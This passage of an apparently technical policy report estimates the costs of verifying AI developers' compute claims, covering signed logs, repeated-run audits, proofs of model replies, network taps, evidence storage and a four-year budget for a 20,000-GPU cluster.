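| Proofs of a model's replies | One 80 GB chip and 290 GB of server memory (measured) | About 72 times the GPU time for each proved reply (measured) | 18.78 MB per proof (measured) | No estimate | Prototype exists | Developer |
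| Taps at the building's edge | $885,000 for 200,000 GPUs (estimated) | 10–100 milliseconds per message (estimated) | Up to 1,460 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs (estimated) | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration (estimated) | Weeks or months (a target) | Developer, perhaps with public money |
| Signed counters or receipts | New or modified chips | Unknown | Small | The chip maker's design team | Several years for receipts (estimated) | Everyone who buys the chips |

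### Logging a million runs a month

In 2009 Crosby and Wallach tested their log on a dual-core desktop computer from 2007, using four days of records from their department's servers, repeated 20 times. The computer added more than 1,750 entries a second. It spent 83% of its time signing digests and less than 3% adding entries to the tree. They expected to reach 10,000 entries a second by signing fewer digests, using faster signatures and moving the signing to other machines.

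A developer that starts a million runs in a 30-day month, and logs the start and end of each, adds about 0.8 entries a second to its log. That is less than a two-thousandth of what the old desktop could handle. The desktop was much slower at looking up old entries, producing only 30 inclusion proofs a second for entries scattered across the log, but an auditor who samples 300 entries would still wait only ten seconds.

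Vandendriessche and colleagues recently timed a larger task, writing a complete signed record of a training run, including the hashes of its files. This took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes, so it added 3% to the running time of the shortest runs and 0.2% to that of the longest. At that speed, a single machine could write a million records in four and a half days.

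Their files were small, and larger files take longer to hash. If a processor hashes one gigabyte a second, it needs more than eight minutes to hash 500 GB of checkpoints from one experiment. This need not delay other research, because CPUs can do the hashing while the GPUs start the next job.

The larger expense is connecting the log to every system that launches work. A developer may start runs through its scheduler, the software that controls its agents, researchers' notebooks and the service that answers customers. Each needs its own code to write entries, and that code has to keep working whenever the system changes. If two engineers spend three months on each of the four systems, the work takes two person-years. At $400,000 per person-year, it costs $800,000, about twenty times the price of the servers.

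### Checking a sample

Catching a false share of 1% requires repeating a sample of 300 experiments. At 80 GPU-hours each, this takes 24,000 GPU-hours, which costs $48,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, regardless of the log's length.

Pre-training is more expensive to check because even a short segment needs thousands of chips. The run of 28 million GPU-hours would occupy 20,000 GPUs for 1,400 hours. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, repeating the segment between two checkpoints takes 20,000 GPU-hours and costs $40,000. Saving one every five minutes cuts this to about $3,300, but storage would rise from 7,000 to 84,000 terabytes if each checkpoint takes 5 terabytes.

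The same trade-off applies to hashes of network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues point out that one hash per packet needs the most storage but takes the least work to recompute. One hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but the developer would have to reproduce all of that month's traffic to check it.

#### Mathematical proofs

Proving everything a model writes takes far too much GPU time to be practical. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference with the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Even proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the GPU time used for inference.

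The price is much lower if an auditor needs only 300 proofs. The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, so proving 300 replies at the prototype's limit of 1,024 tokens takes 47 minutes. The prover also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Together, the two steps cost about $3 in GPU time. The proofs fill less than 6 GB, and an ordinary processor can check them one after another in about an hour and a half.

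Cost is therefore not the main reason to keep FlashProve out of an audit today. The restrictions described earlier matter more.

Earlier proof systems were much slower. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a model of 13 billion parameters. FlashProve takes about a fortieth of that time per token, though the comparison is rough because the chips, the models and the exact claims proved differ. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on checking claims about AI, reports a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how research groups have narrowed the gap between proving and ordinary inference over the past two years.

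The working paper also calculates what a small number of slow proofs could establish. If ten GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 only produced zkLLM proofs, they would complete about 1,100 a day, or one for every 16 million requests. If none failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.28% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same confidence would take about 100 GPUs, if the GPU time per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests.

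Proofs of training have no comparable cost figure because their designers estimate that even a proof of concept for frontier models is about three years away.

### Taps and new chips

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a target cost for the whole checking system of less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Installation should take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new AI chips.

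The taps themselves easily meet the price target. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), Cankaya estimated that tapping all traffic between a site with 200,000 GPUs and the outside world would cost $885,000. That covers about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic as replies to customers would produce, which leaves room for the datasets and remote logins of a research cluster.

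Taps inside the building cost more because much more data moves there. Cankaya estimates that they would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the data centre's cost for the network that connects the chips to storage, and 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical links between groups of chips. Many of the shortest links are copper cables, which have no simple equivalent of a glass splitter. Equipment to tap them would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

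A tap that delays messages has little effect on customers, who might wait a few hundredths of a second longer for a reply, but a broken tap is more serious. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day, so an hour without a connection costs about $4,200, nearly as much as one of the $5,000 chips. Spare taps are therefore worth buying.

These estimates cover only parts, and Cankaya and colleagues expect engineers' time to cost more, even for a small demonstration. The building also has to stop signals from bypassing the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the materials for cheap enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment below 1% of the cluster's cost. That could still be almost 100 times the cost of the taps, and it excludes the wages of guards and inspectors.

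#### The price of a slower cluster

Chip features would avoid much of this building work, but they take years to develop and could slow the chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs supply about $350 million of compute a year. A 1% slowdown would cost $3.5 million a year, more than the salaries of eight engineers.

Some data-centre chips already offer a confidential mode, which encrypts data moving between the server and the chip. The slowdown depends heavily on how often a program moves data. A developer can measure it by running a sample of its own jobs with the mode on and off. It should test short jobs separately, because they spend a larger share of their time loading data than long training runs do.

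### Costs that papers often leave out

#### Keeping the evidence

If an auditor can ask for old evidence at any time, the developer has to keep all of it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 100,000 GPUs that generate text around the clock. They assume that each token is sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead, so a year of outgoing traffic takes up 1,260 petabytes. The hashes take up another 200 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic alone would cost about €22.5 million, at €500 per 28-terabyte drive.

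Cankaya and colleagues call this a pessimistic limit, since putting several tokens in each packet and compressing the data could reduce it by several orders of magnitude. Storing one hash for every 150 packets would also cut the space needed for hashes from 200 petabytes to about 1.3. The price covers only one copy on bare drives, so the developer also has to pay for servers, electricity, replacement drives and probably a second copy.

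Few organisations keep raw traffic for long. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* mentions a US rule that required federal agencies at the strictest level of logging to keep full copies for 72 hours. The government replaced it with a risk-based rule in May 2026. For an auditor to sample a whole quarter, a developer would need to keep its traffic at least 30 times as long as the old rule required.

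To be able to repeat old runs, the developer has to store the records and also keep the software, and sometimes the type of chip, that produced them. Preparing to repeat a run from last month may take an hour, while repeating one from three years ago may require an engineer to rebuild a discarded software environment.

#### Staff and false alarms

Every mismatch takes time to investigate, even if the cause is a damaged disk. Suppose a test wrongly flags 3% of 12,000 runs in a quarter and each case takes 40 hours to resolve. The developer would spend 14,400 hours on 360 false alarms. At $200 an hour, that is about $2.9 million, or 60 times the cost of repeating 300 experiments.

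Most cases should therefore start with an automatic second test, such as a repeat on another machine, which might settle nine out of ten for a few dollars each. Only the remaining 36 would need 40 hours of staff time each, at a total cost of $288,000.

#### Friction for researchers

Extra steps slow down researchers who start many small jobs the most. If each of 48,000 experiments a year takes one minute of form-filling, researchers lose 800 hours, worth $160,000. If agents start a million runs a month and a person has to spend a minute describing each one, the work would require about 100 full-time staff. The launching software would have to fill in nearly all the fields, and a person could describe a whole sweep at once.

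Signed records can cost researchers more than a short delay, because the platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built accepts no custom code.

A cluster that blocks unlogged jobs also depends on the log server. If a failure left all 20,000 GPUs idle for an hour, the developer would lose $40,000 of compute. The actual loss would usually be smaller, since jobs already running can continue, but the risk justifies a second server.

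### A budget for 20,000 GPUs

Suppose a developer buys assurance in three steps. It first publishes digests of a log that covers its scheduler records, then lets an auditor repeat a sample of runs, and finally installs taps. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- The GPUs and their servers cost $780 million, based on Cankaya's figure of about $10 million for 256, and last four years.
- The developer runs 48,000 experiments of 80 GPU-hours a year and one pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours. It uses the rest of the cluster for inference.
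- An engineer or auditor costs $400,000 a year, or $200 an hour, and an inspector costs $200,000 a year.
- Each experiment leaves half a terabyte of checkpoints, and the pre-training run leaves 7 petabytes.
- A 28-terabyte drive costs $600, and servers and electricity double the price.

| Item | Further assumption | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Log digests** | | **$0.84 million** | **$0.82 million** |
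| Log servers | Two at $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| Connections to four launching systems | Two person-years | $800,000 | |
| Upkeep and answers to the auditor | One person | | $400,000 |
| Auditor | Half a person | | $200,000 |
| Witnesses | Three at $20,000 | | $60,000 |
| Researchers' time | One minute per experiment | | $160,000 |
| **Repeated runs** | | **$2.83 million** | **$1.82 million** |
| Making research code repeatable | Three person-years | $1.2 million | |
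| Checkpoint storage | Two copies, kept for six months | $1.63 million | |
| GPU time | 1,200 experiments and 14 one-hour segments of pre-training | | $750,000 |
| Preparing the repeats | Two hours per experiment | | $480,000 |
| False alarms | 2% of repeated experiments, 40 hours each | | $190,000 |
| Auditor | One more person | | $400,000 |
| **Taps** | | **$17.0 million** | **$1.8 million** |
| Taps at the building's edge | A tenth of Cankaya's estimate, doubled for spares | $200,000 | |
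| Enclosures, sensors and jamming | 1% of hardware cost | $7.8 million | |
| Traffic storage | A tenth of the worst case, two copies, kept for a year | $2.5 million | |
| Isolated computers for checking traffic | 64 GPUs | $2.5 million | |
| Design, testing and installation | Ten person-years | $4.0 million | |
| Inspectors | Five people | | $1.0 million |
| Upkeep and explaining traffic | Two people | | $800,000 |

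Over four years, log digests alone cost about $4.1 million, or 0.5% of the hardware's price. Adding repeated runs brings the total to $14.2 million, or 1.8%. Adding taps as well brings it to $38.4 million, or 4.9%. All three totals are below the working paper's limit of 10%, but only the log digests alone meet its ideal of less than 1%.

The largest uncertainty is the cost of storing traffic. If better packaging saved nothing, that storage would cost $25 million instead of $2.5 million, more than all the other one-off items together. The cost of storing two copies of the checkpoints would rise from $1.6 million to about $13 million if an agreement required the developer to keep them for five years instead of six months.

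#### What each step adds

The digests fix the list of runs the auditor samples from, and the auditor can compare the GPU-hours in the list with what 20,000 chips could have supplied. The digests don't expose invented runs or work that bypasses the scheduler.

Repeating runs helps an auditor detect invented results. If a fifth of a pre-training run's segments are false, an auditor who repeats 14 segments has a 95% chance of finding a false one. A developer that doubts the value of all this could start by having 59 experiments repeated each quarter, which is enough to detect false results if they make up 5% of the total.

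Taps mainly guard against the export of a secretly trained model and do little to verify a count of experiments. Spending $24 million over four years on them makes sense if the auditor's main concern is a large undeclared training run. For a developer that only wants to support its published number of experiments, the money would be better spent on a larger sample and on inspections of individual machines.

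Signed counters or hardware receipts could replace some of the taps once chips include them. If they raised the price of the chips and servers by 1%, they would cost $7.8 million, as much as the enclosures and sensors. A 0.5% slowdown would add $1.75 million a year, about what the taps cost to run.

The developer would pay for nearly all of this. The Illinois law already requires large developers to hire their own auditor, and a cloud company that installs taps or meters would pass the cost on to its customers. Public money is best spent on designing and testing the taps, since every developer could use the result and none has much reason to pay for it alone. The cost of logging is mostly fixed, so a developer with 200 GPUs would pay almost the same $1.7 million for digests in the first year, more than a fifth of the price of its hardware. It would need a shared logging service.

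None of the three steps tests whether an AI system directed a run. If two people each spend half an hour reviewing each of 400 transcripts a quarter, the review takes 400 hours a quarter and costs $320,000 a year. This is less than a fifth of the yearly cost of running the taps, and the review is the only one of these measures that directly tests the reported share of 40%.
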